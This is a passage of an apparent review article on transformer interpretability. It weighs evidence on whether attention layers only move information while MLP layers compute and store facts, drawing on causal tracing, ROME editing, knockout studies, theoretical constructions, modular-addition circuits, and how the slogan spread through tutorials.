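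Results for individual facts often differ from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". In the larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention's parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in these models.

### The hypothesis and what the traces can support

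Meng and colleagues called their explanation the "localized factual association hypothesis". It holds that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties to it. Attention in high layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token. They noted that this agreed with the view of MLPs as stores of knowledge and with the copying role of attention in the 2021 framework. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact equally well.

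The traces alone can't establish this. Suppose an early MLP looks up "Seattle" and a later component passes it on. Restoring the later component's clean output would also bring back "Seattle", because that output already contains the answer. A large effect therefore shows that a component's output matters for this task, but not whether the component stored, computed or received the information, or whether it does only one kind of work. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines its measure as a "task-specific activation-restoration score".

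Restoring a component and removing it can also give opposite results. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in a damaged run fully recovers the answer, but removing one from a healthy run has no effect. If both are required, restoring one recovers nothing and removing one destroys the answer.

### Rewriting a fact

To test storage more directly, Meng and colleagues changed weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of the MLP's inner activations at the last subject token, averaged over texts that end in the subject's name. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, which they find by optimisation. The edited matrix is

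$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*} ,$$

where $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and any key $k$ with $k^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 0$ gives the same output as before. In the 2020 account each neuron had its own key. Here a key is a pattern across all the neurons of the MLP.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, the model nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so in 96.4% of cases when the sentence was rephrased. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from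 St. Peter's Basilica.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value weights of a late attention layer. The model then completed the training sentence with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described a symbol of France. They took this as support for the view that MLPs recall facts while attention predicts particular words. But this edit and the MLP edit also differed in method and depth, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether attention can hold facts.

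ROME doesn't require an MLP either, since any linear map can serve as a key-value store. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the method to several matrices in Mamba, a type of language model with neither attention nor separate MLPs. A successful edit shows that a matrix can be made to supply a fact, but it doesn't show that the matrix supplied the original one.

### Edits that succeed away from the traces

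If a trace shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, tracing effects and editing results both peaked in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows and nine of its 28 layers.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found almost no relationship between how strongly causal tracing located a fact in a layer and how well ROME could edit the fact there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

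ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for rephrased sentences and for several other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most in an artificial task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

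Hase and colleagues accept causal tracing as a way to find where a model's activations carry information about a fact, but not where changing the weights would best alter the model's answer. To explain why edits work in other layers, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but extends it well beyond the middle layers.

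The study found that an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds no sign of the fact, which makes ROME much weaker evidence for the storage claim. It doesn't show that attention stores facts, because it traced and edited only MLPs.

### Following a fact to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model retrieves a fact, not just where it might be stored. One motive was the mismatch between tracing and editing. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

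"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" mainly used attention knockout, which relies on the fact that only attention connects positions. The method sets the attention weights between chosen positions to zero in several neighbouring layers and measures the change in the answer's probability. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

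The vector at the last subject token changes a great deal through the layers. Geva and colleagues read it with the logit lens and measured the share of its top 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at this position to zero, the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

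This is good evidence that early MLPs help build up, or "enrich", the subject's vector. However, the measure counts related words, not correct facts, and some of the drop may come from the general damage of removing ten consecutive sublayers.

The last step happens at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues converted each sublayer's output there into words and looked for cases where the top word was the model's final answer. They found at least one such "extraction event" in attention for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, and in an MLP for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share for attention to 30.2%.

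The answer's average rank was about 1,000 in the subject's vector but first in attention's output. If attention only moved the vector, the answer should already have ranked near the top there. Part of this jump may come from the lens, which can miss an attribute that the vector represents in a form other than the word itself, but turning that form into the right word is also a transformation.

### Attention heads that hold facts

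Geva and colleagues then looked for the facts in the weights of the attention heads. They multiplied each head's OV matrix by the token embeddings on both sides, much as Elhage and colleagues had done for their one-layer model. For each extraction event, they checked whether any head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. They found such a head for 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings from subject to answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads that appeared most often encoded hundreds of them.

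The finding counts against two parts of the common description. A head that receives a token of a subject's name and writes the subject's attribute does more than route information, and the association it uses is stored in attention weights rather than in an MLP. The one-layer model that linked "Israel" to "Knesset" had no MLPs, but GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do, and their heads still encode facts. Geva and colleagues contrast the result with the "commonly held belief that MLPs hold such information".

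The check is approximate because it used the embeddings of single tokens, whereas a head in layer 30 receives a vector that many layers have already changed. But using raw embeddings also strengthens the case against the storage claim, because they have not passed through any MLP that could have supplied the fact. (The embeddings hold some associations of their own, though far fewer than the enriched vectors.) A more serious limitation is that Geva and colleagues read these mappings from the weights without removing them to see whether the model lost the facts. They also found no head with the right mapping for most extraction events.

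*InversionView* (2024) offers another reading of the extraction events. Geva and colleagues examined the combined output of all heads in a layer, so the answer may rank first in that output only because several heads each contributed some support for it.

### Many partial answers added together

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined heads individually, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. For each head, they calculated how much its attention to the subject and its attention to the relation each contributed directly to the score of a word. In a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four mechanisms at the last position:

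- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs raise the scores of many words of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

Chughtai and colleagues argue that models mostly recall facts by adding up contributions from different components. For example, a subject head might add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while a relation head adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". Neither head alone singles out an answer, but together they give "Italy" 4 and the others 2. One sign that models work this way is that subject heads "misfire". A head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks for his country.

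This complicates the account by Geva and colleagues, in which the last position uses the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's vector. It also gives the MLPs at the last position a different role from the early MLPs, since the later MLPs' direct effect narrows the kind of answer and hardly depends on the subject. The analysis covers only direct effects on the output, using a small set of handwritten prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues say they study only part of what the MLPs do.

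The subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe also show how hard it is to tell whether a head stores a fact or reads it from the vector. When such a head receives the enriched vector for Michael Jordan and writes "basketball", the head itself may hold the link between the man and the sport. Or an early MLP may have added "plays basketball" to the vector, and the head only turns this into a word. Chughtai and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which early MLPs look up facts and heads extract them. The mappings that Geva and colleagues found from raw tokens fit the first explanation better, and a model could well use both mechanisms.

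### Whether the stored patterns are knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also challenged the storage claim in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, which calls the "knowledge neuron" thesis "at best, an oversimplification". That thesis comes from Dai and colleagues (2022), who argued that a fact can be traced to between two and five MLP neurons.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, much as switching off a knowledge neuron makes the model less likely to recall a fact. But such changes reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of sentences. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that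 often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues concluded that these neurons store patterns of which words occur together.

ROME did little better in these tests. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit made it name Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Causal tracing also showed no separate sites for MLPs and attention for grammar or for many facts.

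Meng and colleagues had already stated that their edits work in one direction only. Models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training also often fail to infer "B is A", so this failure doesn't distinguish an edited fact from one the model learned in training. Chughtai and colleagues explain this "reversal curse" by the one-way path from a subject to its attributes. The toothache example is harder to dismiss because the unedited model gave the same advice for both wordings.

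Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "knowledge". If knowledge requires consistency across synonyms and reversals, MLPs may not store it, but the one-way mappings in attention heads wouldn't qualify either. Niu and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond MLP weights, to attention and to how the layers work together. They reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model better may not help in changing it, and blame the poor results on the narrow focus on MLPs.

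### Newer models and less tidy results

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the research on finding and editing facts as strong evidence that MLPs are "a locus of factual storage". The phrase "a locus" leaves room for others, which matters because tests on newer models have found that attention plays a larger part.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main interventions on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had the strongest effect. In Qwen models, restoring early attention also had a strong effect. They then restored the whole vector but held the most important layers of one type in their corrupted state, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

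| Model | Recovery lost without attention | Recovery lost without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention hardly matters in the two Qwen-based models. But when Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers to zero, these models produced far fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues trust this last test more because, they argue, information can bypass a single attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

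The interventions don't fully support that conclusion. Names often have several tokens, and only attention can move information from the earlier tokens to the last one. Early attention would therefore be essential even if it stored nothing and only assembled the name. Choe and colleagues say the cause of the difference between the models is unclear.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Early to middle MLPs at the last subject token mattered in these models too, but the peak in their effect was weaker, which suggests that recall is spread more widely.

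Attention heads carry much of the information about the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations which of five relations a sentence expressed. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, classifiers using the outputs of individual heads reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for those using the full activations at the attention stage and 85.9% at the MLP stage. These results show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

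Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how few layers a subject's vector must pass through before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let a chosen set of layers process "Angela Merkel" and replaced the activations in the layers between them with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it didn't need the replaced layers to process "Angela Merkel".

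In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, recalling most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, the model could also use at least one alternative set of layers, which was deeper and longer. Hochman and colleagues think this could explain why tracing doesn't predict where editing works, because an edit may succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. Each step in their experiment is a whole layer, including both attention and the MLP, so the results don't separate the contributions of the two.

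## Constructions and training experiments that separate the two sublayers

Tracing, editing and knockout are done on a trained model, so they show how the work is divided between attention and MLPs in that model, but not whether it could have been divided differently. Researchers have investigated this by proving what each sublayer could compute with suitable weights, and by training models with one part held fixed.

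### An MLP neuron built as an attention head

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that attention heads can do the work of an MLP. Their proof applies to MLPs whose activation function is SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A softmax over two positions already contains the function $\sigma$, known as the sigmoid. If one position scores 0 and the other scores $-z$, the weight on the position that scores 0 is

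$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-z}} = \sigma(z) .$$

Now take a single MLP neuron with key $k$ and value $v$. For an input $x$, it computes $z = x \cdot k$ and adds $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,v$ to the residual stream. To get the same result from an attention head, Huben and Morris add a constant "bias" token to every text and use a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and to that token. The QK circuit gives the position a score of 0 against itself and $-z$ against the bias token. The OV circuit maps $x$ to $zv$ and the bias token to zero. The head's output is then

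$$\sigma(z)\, z v + \sigma(-z)\cdot 0 = \mathrm{SiLU}(z)\, v .$$

If $z = 2$, the position puts a weight of 0.88 on itself and receives $1.76v$. If $z = -2$, the weight is 0.12 and the position receives $-0.24v$. The head computes a non-linear function even though its OV map is linear, because the attention weight and the vector it multiplies both depend on $x$.

Because the outputs of attention heads are summed, one head per neuron reproduces the whole MLP. The match is exact for SiLU activations. Rescaled SiLU also approximates GELU to within about 0.02 and ReLU arbitrarily closely. The theorem doesn't cover the gated MLPs used in many newer models.

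The conversion is very inefficient. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 attention heads and would need 49,152 more, although each new head's queries, keys and values would be single numbers. Huben and Morris point out that GPT-3's MLPs have twice as many parameters as its attention layers but, once converted, would have about 500 times as many heads. They suggest this could be why researchers have found MLPs harder to interpret.

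The mask also differs from that of any ordinary language model. The weights can reproduce its effect, but only if every position's vector has an extra entry for each position in the context and the scores include a huge constant, which Huben and Morris put at over a billion for GPT-2. They expect this to interfere with standard training methods.

The theorem refutes the routing-only claim if that claim is about what attention *can* do. It shows that attention can also perform non-linear computation, and that it can store any knowledge held in an MLP's keys and values, because the conversion copies all of them into attention weights. The theorem does not refute the isolation claim, since the special mask keeps these heads from connecting positions, and an MLP that works on one position at a time could not replace a head that does connect them.

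But even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. The construction uses one head per neuron, so a layer with 96 heads can't imitate 49,152 neurons, and a head used this way isn't available for anything else. Huben and Morris leave open whether a transformer built this way would be competitive in practice. The closest test is the all-attention layer of 2019, which trained well without a separate MLP, but it had thousands of learned entries per head, whereas this construction needs a single constant token.

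### Repeated averaging erases differences

An earlier theorem seems to point the other way. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in a transformer with neither MLPs nor residual connections, the vectors at all positions tend to become identical as the network gets deeper. A matrix with these vectors as its rows therefore approaches rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector.

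Let $r$ measure how far the table is from the nearest table with identical rows. One attention layer with a single head gives

$$r_{\text{new}} \le c\, r^3 ,$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights. Suppose $c = 1$ and $r = 0.5$. After one layer $r$ is at most 0.125, after two about 0.002, and after three less than 0.00000001.

Averaging with fixed weights would shrink the differences between vectors by a roughly constant factor per layer. Attention shrinks them much faster because its weights depend on the vectors. When the vectors are similar, so are their queries, and all positions end up with nearly the same attention pattern. Each position then averages the same vectors with nearly the same weights, so the next layer starts with vectors that are even more similar.

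The inequality guarantees collapse only if the initial differences or the weights are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it far more widely. When they removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, all three models collapsed rapidly.

Residual connections can prevent the collapse entirely, because they let each position's original vector pass through every layer, so the differences between positions can survive at any depth. The evidence that MLPs counteract the collapse is weaker. In the theorem, an MLP multiplies $c$ by a number that reflects how much it can stretch small differences. A larger $c$ allows a slower collapse but doesn't prove there will be one, since the inequality only sets an upper limit. MLPs didn't seem to help in BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, but Dong and colleagues caution that removing the residual connections gave these MLPs inputs very unlike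 those they were trained on. In a small model that was trained to move two points around a circle and had no residual connections, adding an MLP slowed or stopped the collapse.

The theorem lends little support to the claim that attention needs MLPs to do the real computing, though the paper's title could easily be read that way. Residual connections are enough to avoid the collapse without any MLP. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues had residual connections, and so does the construction by Huben and Morris, who note that it would fail without them because the bias token would vanish after one layer.

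The theorem is more relevant to the word "moving", which implies that information arrives unchanged. Attention that only passes averages along destroys the differences between positions. The residual stream preserves the original information at each position.

### Training with one part frozen

In 2025, a group of researchers asked what a transformer can learn if some of its weights never change. They compared a standard model with three others:

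- In one model, the MLPs kept the random weights they had before training.
- In another, the query and key weights stayed random. Attention patterns still depended on the text, but training couldn't shape how.
- The third, called MixiT, combined positions using random weights that were the same for every text. Its value weights and MLPs could still learn.

The experiments tested the models on retrieval, where the model has to find the answer in its input, and on memorization, where it has to reproduce associations from its training data.

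| Model | Retrieval | Memorization | Bits stored per trainable parameter | Trainable parameters (memorization) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 2.98 | 790,400 |
| Frozen MLPs | 100% | 19% | 1.13 | 394,880 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97% | 69% | 2.25 | 724,352 |
| MixiT | 11% | 67% | 2.18 | 724,736 |

Retrieval requires attention that depends on the text, but it hardly matters whether the model has learned that dependence. Random query and key weights were enough for an induction head to form. MixiT can't form one because it combines the same positions in the same proportions for every text.

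The pattern was reversed for memorization, where making random attention depend on the text raised the score only from 67% to 69%, while training the query and key weights raised it from 69% to 100%.

The frozen-MLP model's low memorization score is the best evidence in these experiments for the storage claim, but freezing the MLPs also removes half of the trainable parameters. If the remaining parameters had stored as much information each as those in the standard model, the frozen-MLP model would have reached about 50%. Having fewer trainable parameters could therefore explain about 50 of the 81 points it lost. The other 31 or so suggest that MLP weights are better suited to this task than the weights that were still trained.

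Query and key weights look more important by the same measure. Freezing them takes only 66,048 parameters out of training, a sixth as many as freezing the MLPs, but it lowered the score by 31 points. The score fell more than twice as much per frozen parameter as it did with the MLPs frozen. The researchers conclude that MLPs are the biggest factor in memorization but that they and attention "collaborate to remember knowledge".

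Such a loss could also occur if the query and key weights help the MLP find the associations rather than store them. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes a division of this kind, in which attention learns to represent different sequences so that a simple classifier could tell them apart, and the MLP transforms the result. An MLP can attach the right answer to a sequence only if the vector it receives for that sequence differs enough from the vectors for other sequences.

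The frozen-MLP model could still train its token embeddings and output matrix, so its 19% score also doesn't show how much attention stores. If attention's value and output weights are the usual size, attention has only about a third of the trainable parameters, and most of the rest are in the embeddings and output matrix. The score does confirm that a model can hold learned associations outside MLPs, as the one-layer model of 2021 had shown.

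Theoretical work has also studied how much attention can memorize on its own. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the inputs, a single attention layer can memorize a number of examples that grows in proportion to its number of heads. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares attention-only models with models that have one attention head and an MLP, using equal numbers of parameters. Accuracy rose linearly with size in the attention-only models but not in the MLP-based ones.

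Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) shows that an MLP with hand-constructed weights can also store facts. The constructed MLP still returns the right value when the key delivered by attention has a small enough error. Like the capacity results for attention, this shows only that the sublayer can store facts. Neither result shows where a large language model stores them.

On ordinary text, drawn from Wikipedia articles and educational web pages, the model with frozen queries and keys predicted the next token nearly as well as the standard one. MixiT did worse, though it came closer than the researchers expected. Much of what a language model gains from attention therefore doesn't require learned attention patterns, although retrieval does require patterns that change with the text.

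In a more extreme version, the researchers left the attention layers and MLPs random and trained only the embeddings and output matrix. With two layers, the model still added decimal numbers with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 24% with eight layers and 23% with 16. The vectors at different positions also grew more alike with depth, which the researchers linked to the collapse that Dong and colleagues had described. The two-layer result is awkward for the computation claim because the MLPs took part in the addition but contained nothing the model had learned.

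MixiT reached 100% on the same addition task with two, eight and 16 layers. A model can therefore add numbers without an attention pattern that responds to them. However, when training can shape attention patterns, some models use them to do part of the arithmetic.

### A product formed by attention

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer performs addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads two numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, where it predicts the sum. They trained it on 30% of all pairs, and it eventually learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

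The model represents each number as an angle by encoding its cosine and sine at several frequencies $w$. To add two numbers, it has to add their angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb ,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb .$$

Both formulas multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. No fixed weighted sum of the two vectors can do that.

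Attention can, because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the numbers. The equals sign puts almost no weight on itself, so each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. As in the construction by Huben and Morris, a softmax over two positions becomes a sigmoid. For one of the four heads, the weight on $a$ is close to

$$A = \tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) ,$$

with $\alpha = 0.29$. (The full fit has a small sine term as well, and explains 99% of the variation in the weight.) Suppose the head's OV circuit turns a number $t$ into $V(t) = p\cos wt + q\sin wt$, where $p$ and $q$ are fixed vectors. The head's output at the equals sign is then

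$$A\,V(a) + (1-A)\,V(b) = \tfrac12\big(V(a)+V(b)\big) + \big(A-\tfrac12\big)\big(V(a)-V(b)\big) .$$

The first term is a plain average. The second contains the products, and multiplying it out gives

$$\alpha\,\big(1-\cos w(a-b)\big)\,\Big[\,p\,\big(1-\cos w(a+b)\big) - q\,\sin w(a+b)\,\Big] .$$

The cosine and sine of the *sum* appear in the output of an attention head, before any MLP has acted. This result from a trained model is evidence against the routing-only claim and against a strict version of the computation claim. A researcher who froze the attention pattern $A$ would miss it, because with $A$ fixed the head looks like a weighted average.

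The curve of the softmax has almost no effect on the model's predictions. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, the predictions improved slightly. The non-linearity comes from multiplying an attention weight by a value.

But attention can't compute the product when $a = b$. The two values are then identical, so how the head weighs them makes no difference, and the factor $1 - \cos w(a-b)$ is zero. This head passes on an average, and the MLP computes the product.

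Also, only two of the four heads form products, each at one frequency. The other two have nearly identical OV circuits and opposite attention patterns, so their products cancel and together they pass on both numbers. The model relies on five frequencies, which leaves the MLP to form the products for at least three of them. Nanda and colleagues found such products in most of the MLP's neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

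Later accounts can overstate attention's role. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the model computes the sums of angles in both the attention and MLP layers, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their work by saying that the non-linear operation "was attributed to the attention mechanism".

Removing all the heads raised the model's loss from almost zero to 24.3, far worse than guessing. A model whose heads only moved information would also fail, because by the isolation claim $a$ and $b$ can reach the equals sign only through the heads. The result therefore doesn't add evidence of computation in attention.

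### The same task with a different division of labour

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model needs attention for the multiplication. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Both learned the task.

The model with constant attention uses a method they call the Pizza. Attention can only combine the two angles' vectors in fixed proportions, and their average is

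$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right) .$$

This vector points along half the angle the model needs (or directly away from it). The MLP has to double the angle, and it can do so approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because $|t| = \max(0,t) + \max(0,-t)$. The key approximation is

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t .$$

With $t = w(a+b)/2$, the right-hand side is the cosine of the full angle, $w(a+b)$. The common description is nearly correct for this model, since attention combines the inputs in fixed proportions and the MLP does the non-linear part of the addition.

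This method works poorly when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to zero and contains almost no information about the sum. If the model uses this method, its confidence should therefore depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$, and it does. For single frequencies, a formula with this dependence explained about 99% of the variation in the model's output scores, compared with about 75% for the formula without it. The model uses several frequencies, which reduces this problem because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

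Zhong and colleagues call the method that multiplies angles directly the Clock. To find out when models learn it, they introduced an "attention rate", which blends learned attention patterns with constant ones. At low rates the models mostly learned the Pizza and at high rates mostly the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider models. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number.

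This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one type of sublayer does computation. The models performed the same task with the same accuracy, but how they divided the computation between attention and MLPs changed with the width of the model and the strength of attention. Only about a third of the one-layer models that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the other models' methods largely unexplained.

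The two methods may also differ less than their names suggest. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compared transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, and plain MLPs, and found that first-layer neurons had much the same simple form in all of them. Attention can therefore combine the numbers in different ways without leading to very different neurons afterwards.

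In a more complicated task, attention did less of the arithmetic. *Assign and Add* (2026) examined a model with at least two layers that learned modular addition with and without variables, so it sometimes had to look up what a symbol stood for before adding. The second layer's attention selected specific tokens, and that layer's OV matrix and MLP then did the addition together. Tests on the model's activations showed that the MLP was critical. The QK circuit selected what to move, as the 2021 framework describes, but the OV circuit took part in the calculation.

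## How the description was repeated from 2022 to 2026

Small models trained on addition can divide the same work between attention and MLPs in different ways. While researchers were finding this out, other writers kept repeating the short description in articles, lectures, surveys and research papers, some with its qualifications and some without. A dozen or so hand-picked texts can show what happened to the wording but not how common the belief is, especially since a text that contains the phrase is easier to find than one that avoids it.

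### Explanations for newcomers

In April 2022, Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* introduced general readers to the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues. Of the four claims, the article contains only isolation, the claim that only heads can move information to other places in the text. The heads it describes must also store learned associations, because they look them up. Given "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", a head finds "Smith" and looks up the word it learned in training to associate with "Smith", which here is "Smith" again. The article also quotes Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who guessed that attention was doing "a whole lot of stuff that we don't know".

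By December 2022, the other claims were appearing alongside the first. In *Some intuitions about transformers*, a blog post written after a week at an interpretability start-up, Arora recommends thinking of attention as information flow. He has good reason to, because this makes clear why an induction head needs a partner in an earlier layer.

Arora then writes that most of the computation happens in the MLPs, citing their share of the arithmetic, which he puts at 80% for the language model OPT-175B. That is too high. The model has the standard two-to-one ratio of MLP to attention parameters, so the share can't exceed two thirds. But no such figure could support the claim about computation, because a sublayer can perform most of the multiplications without contributing most to the choice of the next word.

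The rest of the post separates the two roles less clearly than the slogan does. Arora suspects that MLPs do the same thing as a head's OV map, with a ReLU added to discard information. He also compares the transformer to a Turing machine, with attention as the instruction table, which determines what the machine computes.

In late 2022 or later, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a long reference work for people entering the field. He offers the division between moving and processing information as an intuition but hedges it in the detailed entries, where he describes moving information as "one of the main functions" of a head and computing a feature as "more often done by the MLP layers".

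Nanda's main example is a head that helps complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Earlier layers have attached the location to "Tower", and the head copies it to "in". Nanda writes that computing this information isn't the head's job. But in his account, the head's output weights also convert "I am located in Paris" into an instruction to output "Paris", which changes the information's meaning as well as its position. He also points out that the model might reach the same answer through a skip-trigram, Eiffel … in → Paris, in which case the head itself would hold the association.

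Many more people have probably met the division in a video. In *Let's build GPT*, which has about 7.6 million views, Karpathy (2023) programs a small transformer from scratch in just under two hours. The video's chapters build attention from a plain average of the earlier positions, and one presents attention as communication. In *The block for communication followed by computation*, Breno recorded the lesson as a "great principle", in which self-attention is the communication and "the feedforward linear layer" is the computation. If that layer were only linear, the principle would not distinguish it from attention, because a head already applies a linear map to everything it moves.

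*The Transformer Block*, another set of notes on Karpathy's code, is more careful. It puts the slogan in quotation marks and then correctly explains that attention mixes information across positions and the MLP applies a non-linear function at each position. A programming guide from Tufts University acknowledges that it is mostly the same as Karpathy's lecture, apart from the training data and some added explanations. This is one way the lecture's framing can reach university courses.

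Two undated teaching pages illustrate the computation and storage claims. Oakland University's *Transformer Block* correctly states that the MLP processes each token independently, and adds that the "thinking" happens there. A DeepLearning.AI lesson, *the transformer block*, presents the MLP as a store of statistics about the next word. The instructor says that a transformer block without attention could still complete "Shawshank" with "Redemption", but a model without any MLPs, such as the smallest one in the 2021 framework, could also do this. The instructor does call the description "a high level intuition".

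### A survey and a philosophical argument

Writers for specialists kept more of the qualifications, though often not in the sentence that gave the main description. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as gathering information from the positions it attends to and writing it to the current one. The paper's formula multiplies each vector by the head's OV matrix, so readers who follow the mathematics can see that the head changes what it gathers.

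They simplify in other ways too. They describe the QK and OV circuits as responsible for "respectively reading from and writing to the residual stream", but the OV circuit also reads, since $W_V$ extracts the content the head passes on. They also write that Geva and colleagues equated the MLP's computation with retrieval from a key-value memory, whose keys act as pattern detectors, though Geva and colleagues had put both points more cautiously in 2020.

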